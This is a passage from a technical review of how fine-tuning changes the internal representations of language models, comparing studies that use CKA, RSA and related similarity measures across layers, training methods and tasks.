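*Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) used linear CKA to compare all layers of BERT and XLNet with all layers of their fine-tuned versions. The four fine-tuning tasks were MNLI, matching questions with sentences that answer them (QNLI), spotting duplicate questions (QQP) and judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). The results are heat maps without printed values, but the top layers are clearly the least similar to their pretrained counterparts. In XLNet, the top layers of a model fine-tuned on one task were unlike every layer of the models fine-tuned on the other three.

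In BERT, the sentiment model's top layers changed most. Wu and colleagues note that sentiment is the only one of the four tasks that takes single sentences as input. Their stimuli were also single sentences, from a standard collection of parsed text, so they were closer to the sentiment model's training inputs than to the other models'. The larger change may be another case of the effect Merchant and colleagues saw with SQuAD questions.

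*Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) used SVCCA to compare the 24-layer version of BERT with its fine-tuned versions, and found that the distance from the base model grew with depth. Stretching some directions in the upper layers could be enough to lower CKA, but SVCCA largely ignores stretching. The paper also found that attention patterns changed mainly in the last layers.

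Hao and colleagues also compared pairs of runs that differed only in random seed. The distance between the two runs also grew with depth. The increase was clearest in the last layers for MNLI and SST-2, and became obvious from layer 13 for MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset. Part of the change in a model's later layers is therefore specific to that run.

In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) compared labels instead of individual stimuli. For a task such as part-of-speech tagging, they grouped the activations by correct label and measured the distance between each pair of groups. They then correlated the distances before fine-tuning with those after, which amounts to RSA with one row per label.

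The correlation stayed above 0.5 even in BERT's higher layers for all four tasks that Zhou and Srikumar could test this way. They consider this surprisingly high and conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the relative positions of the labels. The same correlation would be barely acceptable by the 0.5 cut-off mentioned earlier.

They also computed the label distances in a smaller BERT model, once from training data and once from test data. The two sets correlated at 0.82 to 0.96 before fine-tuning, depending on the task, but at only 0.44 to 0.78 afterwards. If two samples from the same fine-tuned layer agree no better than that, a correlation a little above 0.5 with the base model may be close to the highest one could expect. The comparison is rough because it involves two different models.

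They also found that lower layers move slightly. In layer 2, the labels' centres shifted by a few units, mostly in similar directions, while in layer 12 they shifted by up to about 13 units in many directions. Some of the apparent stability of lower layers may therefore come from a shared shift, which does not change the Euclidean distances between points.

### Blocks of similar layers

In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) fine-tuned three relatives of BERT (RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA) on twelve tasks. They used linear CKA to compare every pair of layers, using the classifier token's activation for each validation example.

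Phang and colleagues found that the layers of nearly every fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT model fell into two blocks, with high similarity within each block and low similarity between them. In a 24-layer ALBERT model trained on a small entailment dataset, the first block covered roughly the first ten layers and the second covered the rest. The first block resembled the base model. The top layers resembled none of the base model's layers, so fine-tuning had not simply moved existing processing to a different depth. ELECTRA models mostly lacked the two blocks, and the researchers think ELECTRA's different pretraining task may be the reason.

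If the late layers are so similar, some may be unnecessary. Phang and colleagues passed activations from an intermediate layer straight to the trained classifier, without further training. A RoBERTa model that classifies Yelp reviews scored 95.5 without its top four layers and 96.1 with them. Removing almost any number of layers from ELECTRA ruined its performance, as one would expect, since it has no block of similar late layers.

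Low similarity scores at the first layer can be misleading. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) reports near-zero CKA between the input and output of RoBERTa's first layer. The classifier token enters that layer with the same vector for every text, so centring reduces the input matrix to zero and leaves no differences between texts to compare. The low score is therefore not evidence that the first layer is important. Including the layer in training rather than excluding it changed average performance by less than 0.2 percentage points.

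The late block could also be misleading, since Nguyen and colleagues traced similar blocks in image classifiers to a few images with extreme activations. Phang and colleagues did not test for such inputs, but their removal experiment suggests that these are not the full explanation. The classifier has to judge nearly every review correctly from layer 8, and agreement on a handful of unusual reviews would not be enough for that. Using only the classifier token also avoids the contrast between ordinary tokens and full stops, one likely source of extreme values.

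The classes themselves are a more plausible cause. Suppose the difference between favourable and unfavourable reviews accounts for half the variance in two layers. Suppose the other half is spread evenly over 100 directions, and these are completely unrelated in the two layers. With many stimuli, linear CKA is

$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 100 \times 0.005^2} \approx 0.99$$

The layers would look almost identical even though they agree only on the class. This could also explain why Phang and colleagues found the late layers similar across random restarts, while Hao and colleagues found that runs diverge in those layers. The direction that encodes the class probably has the most variance, so it would dominate CKA but not SVCCA.

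Two further calculations could distinguish between the explanations. The first computes CKA without the examples that have the most extreme activations, as Nguyen and colleagues did with images. The second computes CKA within a single class. If the blocks remain in the first but disappear in the second, they come from differences between the classes.

### Freezing layers from either end

Researchers can use layer-by-layer RSA scores to decide which layers to leave out of training. Shi and colleagues computed these scores for UniXcoder, a 12-layer model of program code, after fine-tuning it on five tasks: code search, duplicate code detection, summarisation, generation and completion. In every task the bottom five layers scored at least 0.95, the bottom seven at least 0.9 and the bottom nine above 0.8. The top layer scored 0.5 or less in all tasks except completion.

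They then froze the embeddings and a growing number of bottom layers. The table gives results for Python code search. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct result, so a perfect score is 1.

| Frozen | Mean reciprocal rank | Time until training converged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.720 | 2 h 35 min |
| Embeddings and bottom 6 layers | 0.727 | 33 min |
| Embeddings and bottom 9 layers | 0.718 | 25 min |
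| Embeddings and bottom 11 layers | 0.694 | 19 min |

The profile was a good but cautious guide to which layers could be frozen here. Performance held up with all nine stable layers frozen, and training only the top layer lowered it by just 0.026. For code summarisation, training only the top layer lowered the quality score negligibly, from 19.15 to 19.10.

However, some information about the code was lost despite a high RSA score. After fine-tuning on code search, probes for token types and syntax did about as well as before, but the accuracy of a probe for the complexity of a program's control flow fell from 89.8% to 62.2%. The top layer had contributed most to that probe, so the loss fits the pattern of larger changes in the top layers, but it is far larger than anything Merchant and colleagues saw in BERT.

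These experiments froze layers only from the bottom, so they cannot show whether the top layers have to change. Wu and colleagues froze either half of BERT for the whole of training:

| Frozen layers | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.43 | 84.05 | 91.40 | 91.00 |
| Bottom six | 93.00 | 84.00 | 91.80 | 90.71 |
| Top six | 91.97 | 82.53 | 90.13 | 90.61 |

Differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be noise. Freezing the bottom half of BERT caused essentially no loss in performance, as the similarity profile would suggest. But freezing the top half lowered scores by no more than about 1.5 points, so BERT can learn these tasks nearly as well without updating the layers that normally change most. In XLNet, the largest loss from freezing the top half was 2.5 points, on QNLI, and the model scored higher on QQP with the top half frozen than with the bottom half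 frozen.

Any low similarity score in the frozen top layers would come entirely from training in the bottom half.

### Generative models

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on two datasets each for sentiment, question answering and translation. They computed CKA between the token activations of the base and fine-tuned models at every layer and plotted it against relative depth.

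In all four models and all six datasets, the largest changes came in roughly the last tenth of the layers. That is about two of the 12 layers in GPT-2 Small and four of the 32 in Llama-2-7B. The paper puts these changes "in the order of 0.7 to 0.9" but doesn't make clear whether this is the CKA score or the amount of change. A CKA of 0.9 would be a mild change and a drop of 0.9 an almost complete one, so only the location of the change is safe to use. (The components that mattered most for the task were largely in other layers.)

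Instruction tuning gives a similar profile. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using CKA over 1,000 texts with token activations averaged within each text. In the largest model, which has 64 layers, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell only to about 0.94 in the last layer.

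The measured effect of fine-tuning depends on the input text, as it did in BERT. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. On ordinary web text, the two models had similar activations at every depth. On prompts that test whether a model follows instructions, similarity was much lower in the later layers.

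Fine-tuning sometimes changes an earlier layer more than the last one. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) computed linear CKA over 150 prompts and found the largest difference at the third-to-last layer. The layer-by-layer profile was almost the same for paraphrased prompts and across three fine-tuning runs with different seeds (correlations of 0.99 in both cases). This is better evidence of a stable location than most profiles provide, but the runs may still have changed the activations in different ways.

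Massive activations alone might produce a late drop in CKA. In some models, they last through the middle layers and end shortly before the output. While they last, they can dominate CKA between tokens, and a fine-tuned model is likely to share them with its base model. The score would then stay near 1 through the middle layers and drop once they disappear, even if fine-tuning had changed all the layers equally. Li and colleagues do not describe leaving out first tokens, so massive activations may explain some of their profiles.

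In roughly the last fifth of OLMo2's layers, the effective rank collapses in both the base and the tuned models. A few directions therefore determine the similarity score, and a modest change in one of them can shift it substantially.

### Evidence for the middle layers

Some experiments suggest that the middle layers matter more than one would expect from their high similarity scores. Zhao and colleagues put low-rank adapters only in the middle of OLMo2-7B, from about 20% to 80% of its depth. The model then solved 37.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 28% when every layer had an adapter. Adapters in only the bottom fifth or only the top fifth gave worse results, even though the top layers change most when training can alter every layer.

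Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, measured where fine-tuning had its effect. They fine-tuned five models on five datasets each, then restored the original weights in a few neighbouring layers at a time and recorded the loss on the task. A larger loss means the model relied more on the new weights in those layers.

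The loss was highest around layers whose activations differed most from those of neighbouring layers before fine-tuning. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, these are layers 8 to 14 of 32. For this model, the rank correlation between a layer's similarity to its neighbours and the loss after restoring that layer was between about −0.84 and −0.88, depending on the dataset. For the other four models, it ranged from −0.51 to −0.97.

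All five models had already been instruction-tuned. For the Llama-2-7B base model, the correlation ranged only from −0.31 to 0.15, so the result may not apply to the first round of fine-tuning, which is what most comparisons with a base model measure. The test also doesn't separate how much a layer's weights changed from how sensitive the output is to that layer. A small change in a sensitive middle layer could raise the loss more than a large change near the output.

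These results are compatible with a late drop in similarity, because a middle layer can add a small component that barely affects the distances between that layer's representations but is used heavily by later layers. RSA and CKA would then show the change mainly in the later layers, where it has become large.

### Why the change appears late

Merchant and colleagues suggest that gradients, which training uses to adjust each weight, weaken with distance from the loss, so the upper layers would change most whatever the task. A reviewer made the same point to Wu and colleagues, who agreed that the pattern looks like a natural consequence of back-propagation. Shi and colleagues object that residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward unchanged, largely prevent gradients from vanishing.

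Another reason to doubt this explanation is that most of these studies trained with Adam or a variant, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. A layer with gradients ten times smaller can therefore still receive updates of about the same size. Weaker gradients could still matter if they are also noisier and successive updates cancel out. However, Zhao and colleagues report larger weight changes in the top layers of their models, so unequal updates may contribute there.

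ALBERT's layers all share one set of weights, so fine-tuning changes every layer by the same amount. Phang and colleagues still found that its early layers resembled those of the base model and its late layers did not. The pattern therefore does not require larger weight changes near the output. In ALBERT, it must come from repeated use of the altered weights, or from the same alteration affecting late activations more than early ones.

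Hao and colleagues point out that a high layer's output has passed through more altered layers than a low layer's, so the difference between the models is expected to increase somewhat with depth. But steady accumulation would make similarity decline gradually. If each of the 64 layers in OLMo2-32B added a small change of equal size, unrelated to the others, and the overall scale of the activations stayed constant, the gap between CKA and 1 would grow in proportion to the number of layers. A final score of 0.94 would then imply about 0.95 at layer 56, but the measured score there was above 0.98. The last layers therefore either add more change than the earlier ones or amplify the change they receive.

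Accumulation also does not easily explain the results for the model whose largest difference came at the third-to-last layer, because its last two layers brought the representations closer together again.

The output format could explain a sharp change in the last layer. UniXcoder's top layer learned to predict missing tokens during pretraining. Code completion is a similar task, and it was the only task after which the top layer still resembled the base model. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a similar effect in OpenVLA, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. One version outputs movements as discrete tokens and the other as continuous numbers. At layer 31, the cosine similarity between the two versions' average activations was 0.917 to 0.938, compared with 0.973 to 0.992 between versions with the same continuous output but different training tasks.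 The two output types also came with different training procedures, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of format.

Format is a poor explanation for changes that begin in the lower layers, such as those from layer 4 or 5 in the parsing model. The task itself seems to matter there, because BERT changed at different depths for different tasks, and the tasks fell in the same order in the freezing experiments. These results show that some tasks benefit from changes to lower layers, but not that a task needs the top layers to change. BERT's performance with its top half frozen is good evidence against such a need.

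Hao and colleagues came closest to distinguishing changes that accumulate across layers from changes made within each layer. They took a fine-tuned BERT, restored one layer's weights to their pretrained values, and measured how far this moved the final representation. Restoring any one of the lowest layers, up to layer 10 of 24, had little effect, while restoring a middle or late layer had more. So no single low layer contributed much to the change at the output, but many small contributions could still add up. Restoring all the low layers together would show whether they do.

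A more complete test would split the change at every layer into two parts. Let $f_l$ be layer *l* of the base model and $g_l$ the same layer after fine-tuning, and let *x* and *y* be the activations that arrive there in the two models. Then

$$g_l(y) - f_l(x) = \big(g_l(x) - f_l(x)\big) + \big(g_l(y) - g_l(x)\big)$$

The first bracket is the change that the layer's new weights make to the base model's activations. The second is the change carried over from earlier layers, after the new layer has processed it. If the first is large only near the output, the late drop in similarity comes from the last layers themselves. If the second dominates, the last layers mostly pass on or amplify earlier changes.

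Running this test on two models trained on the same examples with different output formats, such as a sentiment classifier and a model that writes "positive" or "negative", would show how much of the first part depends on the format. Repeating it with the top layers frozen would show whether that part is necessary for the task.

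## How far different kinds of fine-tuning move a model

A longer run or a higher learning rate usually moves a model further from its base, whatever the training method. To compare methods fairly, researchers need models that started from the same weights and learned the new task about equally well.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct trained on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. The supervised copies learned from answers written by stronger models, DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. The reinforcement-learning copies were rewarded only for correct results, with no penalty for moving away from the base model. Across dozens of training settings, the reinforcement-learning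 models lost much less of their ability on six unrelated benchmarks than supervised models with the same accuracy on the new task.

To see whether the internal geometry differed too, they ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through the base model and supervised and reinforcement-learning models of similar accuracy. They compared the models' representations using CKNNA, a variant of CKA that counts only near neighbours. Similarity to the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. The base model had already been instruction-tuned, so these scores measure only the effect of the last stage.

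Shenfeld and colleagues do not report which layer they used, how they turned a paragraph into one vector, how many neighbours they counted or which task the models had learned. The layer matters a lot because a score of 0.56 would be less surprising at the last layer than at a middle one. They describe the accuracies only as similar and give no spread across training runs.

The formula in the paper's appendix also differs from the usual CKNNA. Both its numerator and its denominator count only pairs that are neighbours in both models, so pairs that stop being neighbours do not lower the score. For the earlier eight-stimulus layer with one direction scaled tenfold, the usual formula gives 0.42 and this one gives 1. If the code follows the printed formula, a score of 0.56 means a large change even among the neighbours the two models still share, but if it follows the usual one, much of the drop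 could come from lost neighbours.

Linear CKA, a global measure, also shows little change from reinforcement learning. *PRISM* (2026) follows three models through mid-training, a stage of further training on mathematics, code and science, and then through reinforcement learning. Linear CKA between each model's representations before and after reinforcement learning stayed above 0.998 at every layer, on three different sets of texts. Mid-training lowered it to about 0.63 at the last layer of Granite 3.3 on mathematics problems, so the measure can detect a large change there. It may be less sensitive in the middle layers, because it uses averaged token vectors, which massive activations can dominate.

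Mid-training also changed Granite's weights about 580 times as much as reinforcement learning did, which makes that contrast weak evidence of how the two methods would compare at equal task performance.

It is unclear whether supervised fine-tuning would lower a global score as far as 0.56. Zhao and colleagues found a CKA of about 0.94 in the last layer of a 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. As in Wu and Khosla's simulation, supervised fine-tuning could rearrange the representations of nearby paragraphs but mostly preserve the broad arrangement of topics, so the global score would change little.

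Two other papers also find that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) measures the angles between the subspaces that a model's features occupy before and after training, and finds considerably smaller angles after reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares circuits, the sets of attention heads that a task depends on, and finds that at peak performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had kept 15.8 percentage points more of the base model's circuit. The ordering of the two methods is therefore better supported than the size of the gap between 0.94 and 0.56.

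### Does staying close to the base model's outputs explain it?

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the reduced forgetting in reinforcement learning to training on text that the model itself generates. This mostly strengthens answers the model was already fairly likely to give, while supervised fine-tuning can push the model towards answers it would rarely have produced.

Suppose a base model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Removing the wrong answers while keeping the ratio of A to B gives 75% A and 25% B. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much this new distribution differs from the base model's, is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. Training only on examples that answer B instead leads to a model that always answers B, with a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. The second model has moved much further from the base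 model, even though both fine-tuned models are always right.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning converges to the closest fully correct solution under idealised conditions, which they acknowledge neural networks do not generally meet. They also tested the idea on a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Across training methods, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variance in forgetting in this network, compared with 71% in the language models.

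On this account, supervised fine-tuning does not inherently cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the small network, supervised training on correct labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less. On the chemistry questions, training the language model on its own correct answers behaved much like full reinforcement learning, while an offline method that also learned from wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The source of the training text therefore seems to matter more than whether the method uses rewards.

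These experiments explain forgetting better than they explain the gap in representational similarity. In the small network, the size of the change in activations explained only 52 to 55% of the variance in forgetting, and the relationship differed between training methods. Shenfeld and colleagues did not report how CKNNA varies with KL divergence. A direct test would be to keep a supervised model's outputs close to its base model's and see whether its CKNNA score rises towards 0.94.

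In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran part of this test by fine-tuning instruction-tuned models on mathematics or programming, with a KL penalty in some of the supervised runs. In the two models where they varied the penalty, the strongest setting cut the average change on alignment benchmarks from 4.68 to 2.29 percentage points. Activations also moved less along the directions for concepts such as refusal.

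Reinforcement learning still preserved more of the original behaviour. But Elcock and colleagues describe their reinforcement learning as KL-anchored too, so part of its advantage may come from an explicit penalty that Shenfeld and colleagues left out. Closeness in outputs plausibly explains part of the representational gap, but nobody has shown that it explains all of it.

### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

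Low-rank adapters (LoRA) generally keep a model closer to its base than full fine-tuning does. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) finds this even when both methods perform equally well on the new task, so a weaker fit to the training data cannot fully explain the difference. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports evidence that LoRA also shifts next-token probabilities less during instruction tuning, which fits the explanation based on outputs.

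In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026), full fine-tuning lowered CKA with the pretrained model significantly more than LoRA did in layers 9 to 11, while both methods left the first layer almost unchanged. According to the paper, the larger change is an advantage because it lets the deeper layers adapt more thoroughly to the task.

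How much a model changes also depends on the rank of the update and on the task. *SliceFine* (2025), which trains only small slices of a model's weight matrices, compares updates of rank 1, 3, 5 and 7. On sentiment and grammatical acceptability tasks, a higher rank lowered CKA in the upper layers, but on paraphrase and duplicate-question detection, CKA stayed high even at the larger ranks.

*RandLoRA* (2025) separates the effect of rank from that of the number of trainable parameters in two vision models, CLIP and DinoV2. In CLIP, the deeper the layer, the less the LoRA-tuned model's activations resembled those of a fully fine-tuned model. A full-rank method with the same number of trainable parameters stayed closer to full fine-tuning. This suggests that the low rank itself, and not just the small number of parameters, keeps LoRA from reproducing full fine-tuning. In DinoV2, LoRA's similarity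 to full fine-tuning did not decline with depth, so the result depends on the pretrained model.

*Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) computes CKA at every layer for three pairs of models: pretrained and fully fine-tuned, pretrained and adapter-trained, and fully fine-tuned and adapter-trained. It repeats this for three random seeds. The third comparison shows whether adapter training reached roughly the same solution as full fine-tuning or only moved the model a similar distance.

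### Limiting drift in reward models

Researchers can also restrict representational change deliberately. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this for reward models, which are trained to score preferred responses higher. They first trained a small model on human or AI preference labels, then used it to label new examples for training a larger model. They wanted to know whether the larger model would still judge well on preference datasets it had not seen.

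Their method adds a penalty to the training loss. If $h_t$ is the final-layer activation for response token *t* in the model being trained, $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the corresponding activation in a frozen copy of the original model, and *d* is the number of units, the penalty is

$$\lambda \, \frac{1}{dT} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{ref}} \rVert^2$$

where *T* is the number of response tokens and λ sets the strength. This compares activations coordinate by coordinate, so it also penalises a rotation, which would leave most RSA scores unchanged.

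The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on examples from the HelpSteer3 dataset labeled by a 1-billion-parameter teacher. The numbers are percentage-point gains in accuracy over the teacher. All runs use LoRA, with rank 16 unless the table lists a different rank.

| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful (unseen) | UltraFeedback (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's labels alone | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
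| Added reward for confident predictions | −2.12 | 8.06 | 7.64 |
| LoRA with rank 8 | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Penalty on activation changes | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

The activation penalty gave the best overall balance, though the weight penalty did better on UltraFeedback. Halving the rank or stopping early helped less, so training less does not explain the gains.

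Le and colleagues then measured CKA and CCA distances from the original model. The activation penalty generally reduced drift compared with training on the teacher's labels alone. The strongest penalty (λ = 0.01) kept the activations closest to the original but gave lower accuracy than λ = 0.0001. They conclude that moderate drift works best.

The evidence for an optimum is limited because 0.0001 was the weakest of only three penalties tested. The best value lies between no penalty and 0.001, and a penalty weaker than 0.0001 might work better.

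Drift also cannot be the only influence on transfer. The model trained by rewarding confidence generally drifted more than the anchored model but gained almost as much on the two unseen datasets, though it fell below its teacher on HelpSteer3 itself. When Le and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, the anchored model scored 2.61 points below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to did not solve the problem.

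In a separate test, the anchored Llama model kept more useful information than the unanchored one. Le and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each model's frozen activations to predict the original preference labels. The anchored model's classifier was 4.12 points more accurate on HelpSteer3, and 4.89 and 0.92 points more accurate on the two unseen datasets.

### Further training on text

How far fine-tuning moves a model can depend on the training text, even when the method stays the same. Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, continued training Llama-3-8B to predict the next token on scientific abstracts, news, YouTube comments or a mixture. They added copies of sentences with some words replaced by synonyms or broader terms, such as "instructor" for "coach". They trained some models on copies with only nouns, only verbs or only adjectives replaced, and others on copies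 with all three replaced. For control models, they added repeated copies of the original sentences.

The table gives the final-layer CKA between each fine-tuned model and the original Llama model, averaged over the four text collections, for the experiments that replaced words with broader terms. One method used a language model to choose replacements that fit the sentence, while the dictionary method ignored context.

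| Words replaced | Control | Chosen by language model | Chosen from dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 0.821 | 0.805 | 0.763 |
| Verbs | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.817 |
| Adjectives | 0.799 | 0.789 | 0.783 |
| All three | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.728 |

Averaged across the columns, CKA is 0.810 for verbs and 0.743 for all three parts of speech. Iyer and Shani conclude that the part of speech strongly affects how much a model changes. But about two thirds of this gap also appears in the controls, which contain no replacements. Much of the gap must therefore come from differences in which sentences the models saw or how often they saw them. The controls average 0.796, so further training on unaltered text accounts for most of the drop in CKA from 1.

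Across the 48 models, those that diverged more tended to fit their training data better but predict new text worse. Divergence had a rank correlation of 0.38 with lower training loss and 0.35 with higher perplexity (worse prediction) on held-out text.

Both correlations are modest, and the text collections may explain part of them. Models trained on scientific abstracts diverged most, with an average CKA of 0.751 against 0.79 to 0.80 for the rest, and they would probably also have the most trouble predicting news and YouTube comments. Computing the correlation within each collection would show whether models that diverge more predict worse even when trained on the same collection.

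A larger change did not make the models more useful. The verb models stayed closest to the original, yet after further fine-tuning on seven classification tasks, they had the largest average gains over their controls in six of eight combinations of text collection and replacement type.

### Comparing each model with people

Some studies compare a base model and its fine-tuned version with a third reference, such as human similarity judgements or brain recordings, rather than with each other. This can show whether fine-tuning makes a model more human-like, but not how far the model moved.

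In a hypothetical example with four stimuli (a mouse, a horse, a cup and a sofa), people's distances depend on both kind (animal or object) and size (small or large), the base model's only on kind, and the fine-tuned model's only on size.

| Pair | People | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, horse | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mouse, cup | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mouse, sofa | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Horse, cup | 2 | 1 | 1 |
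| Horse, sofa | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cup, sofa | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The pretrained and fine-tuned models each have a Pearson correlation of 0.5 with people, but a correlation of −0.5 with each other. Fine-tuning has replaced one half of the human arrangement with the other half, without changing how closely the model matches people.

In general, if the two models correlate with the reference at *r* and *s*, their correlation with each other must lie between

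$$rs - \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)} \quad \text{and} \quad rs + \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)}$$

If a model scores 0.9 with people both before and after fine-tuning, the two versions could score anywhere from 0.62 to 1 with each other. If fine-tuning raises the model's score with people from 0.4 to 0.6, the two versions could still score up to 0.97 with each other, so a large gain in human-likeness can come from a small change in geometry.

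Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared 77 models' similarity judgements of 128 everyday objects with people's. They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third, then placed the objects in a 30-dimensional space that fitted its answers. They built the human space from 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people. They scored each model by the share of variance in the human space that its own space explained after being rotated and scaled to fit best.

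Instruction-tuned models matched people significantly better than base models did. Instruction tuning was also the strongest predictor in a regression that included model size, architecture and the amount of training data. The result held for a separate set of emotion words.

For four models, Studdiford and colleagues could follow the score through successive training stages:

| Model | Base | Instruction tuning | Direct preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
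|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella 3B | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.358 | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.424 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |
| OLMo 13B | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |

Fine-tuning did not always improve the match with people. It fell after instruction tuning in Llama, and reinforcement learning undid most of the earlier gain in OLMo 7B.

These scores come from the models' written answers, not their activations. A base model might represent the objects much as people do but score lower because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions and so answers erratically. Jeong's direct comparisons make this plausible, since the activations for emotion concepts were very similar before and after instruction tuning in five of six models. Comparing activations with the same human judgements would show how much of the improvement is in the representations.

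Brain recordings don't require written answers. In *Exploring Similarity Between Neural and LLM Trajectories in Language Processing*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2025) used EEG recordings of electrical activity at the scalp from 12 people reading English and 10 reading Chinese. They fitted a linear regression to predict the EEG signals from a model's activations, then used RSA and CKA to compare the predicted and real signals. Their 16 models include seven pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

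| Measure | English: pairs where tuned model scored higher | English: average change | Chinese: pairs where tuned model scored higher | Chinese: average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 5 of 7 | +0.010 | 3 of 7 | −0.005 |
| CKA | 1 of 7 | −0.008 | 2 of 7 | −0.026 |

Xiao and colleagues report that instruction-tuned models consistently did better in English, while base models often did better in Chinese. They suggest that instruction tuning relies mostly on English data. The RSA scores tend to follow this pattern of results, but if tuning made no difference, the tuned model would still do better in five or more of seven pairs about 23% of the time. On CKA, the base models do better in both languages.

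The regression also limits what these scores show about geometry because, like a trained probe, it may compensate for stretching that would lower a direct RSA score between the base and tuned models. The two sets of recordings differ in reading material as well as language, since the English readers saw film reviews and Wikipedia sentences while the Chinese readers saw novels.

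## Whether a similarity score says anything about behaviour

Studies of fine-tuning often move from a layer profile to a claim about what the model now does. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. The similarity score between the base and fine-tuned models fell at layer *L*.
2. So the arrangement of the stimuli changed at layer *L*.
3. So the model computes something different at layer *L*.
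4. So layer *L* explains the new behaviour.

It is fairly safe to infer from a similarity score that fine-tuning changed how a layer's representations are arranged, although the size of the change is hard to judge and it may have begun at a lower layer. Inferring a change in behaviour from that change in arrangement requires further evidence, and the inference fails in several known cases.

### How well similarity tracks accuracy

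A useful similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and only to those. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested CKA, Procrustes distance and several forms of CCA against this standard. They did not test RSA, but CKA's results are a rough guide to how RSA would have done, because both depend mostly on the largest principal components.

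In one test, researchers deleted principal components from the last layer of pretrained BERT, starting with the smallest, and trained a classifier on what remained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. They counted a deletion as detectable once it changed the layer more than pretraining BERT from a different random seed did.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point |
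|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The classifier's accuracy was 80% with all 768 components, compared with 50% for guessing. CKA did not detect the removal of components until only about 23 were left, and by then the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

The threshold is lenient for a study of fine-tuning, because two separately pretrained models usually differ far more than two fine-tuning runs from the same base model. A threshold based on fine-tuning runs would detect a smaller deletion, but CKA would still give the small components very little weight.

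PWCCA did best on this test but was too sensitive to the random seed. The PWCCA distance from layer 7 of one BERT model to layer 7 of another with a different seed was larger than the distance to any other layer of the same model.

Another test, closer to fine-tuning in practice, uses 100 copies of a pretrained BERT that Thomas McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI, changing only the seed. The copies did about equally well on ordinary examples, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on one set of questions in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it, as with "The judge thanked the baker" and "The baker thanked the judge".

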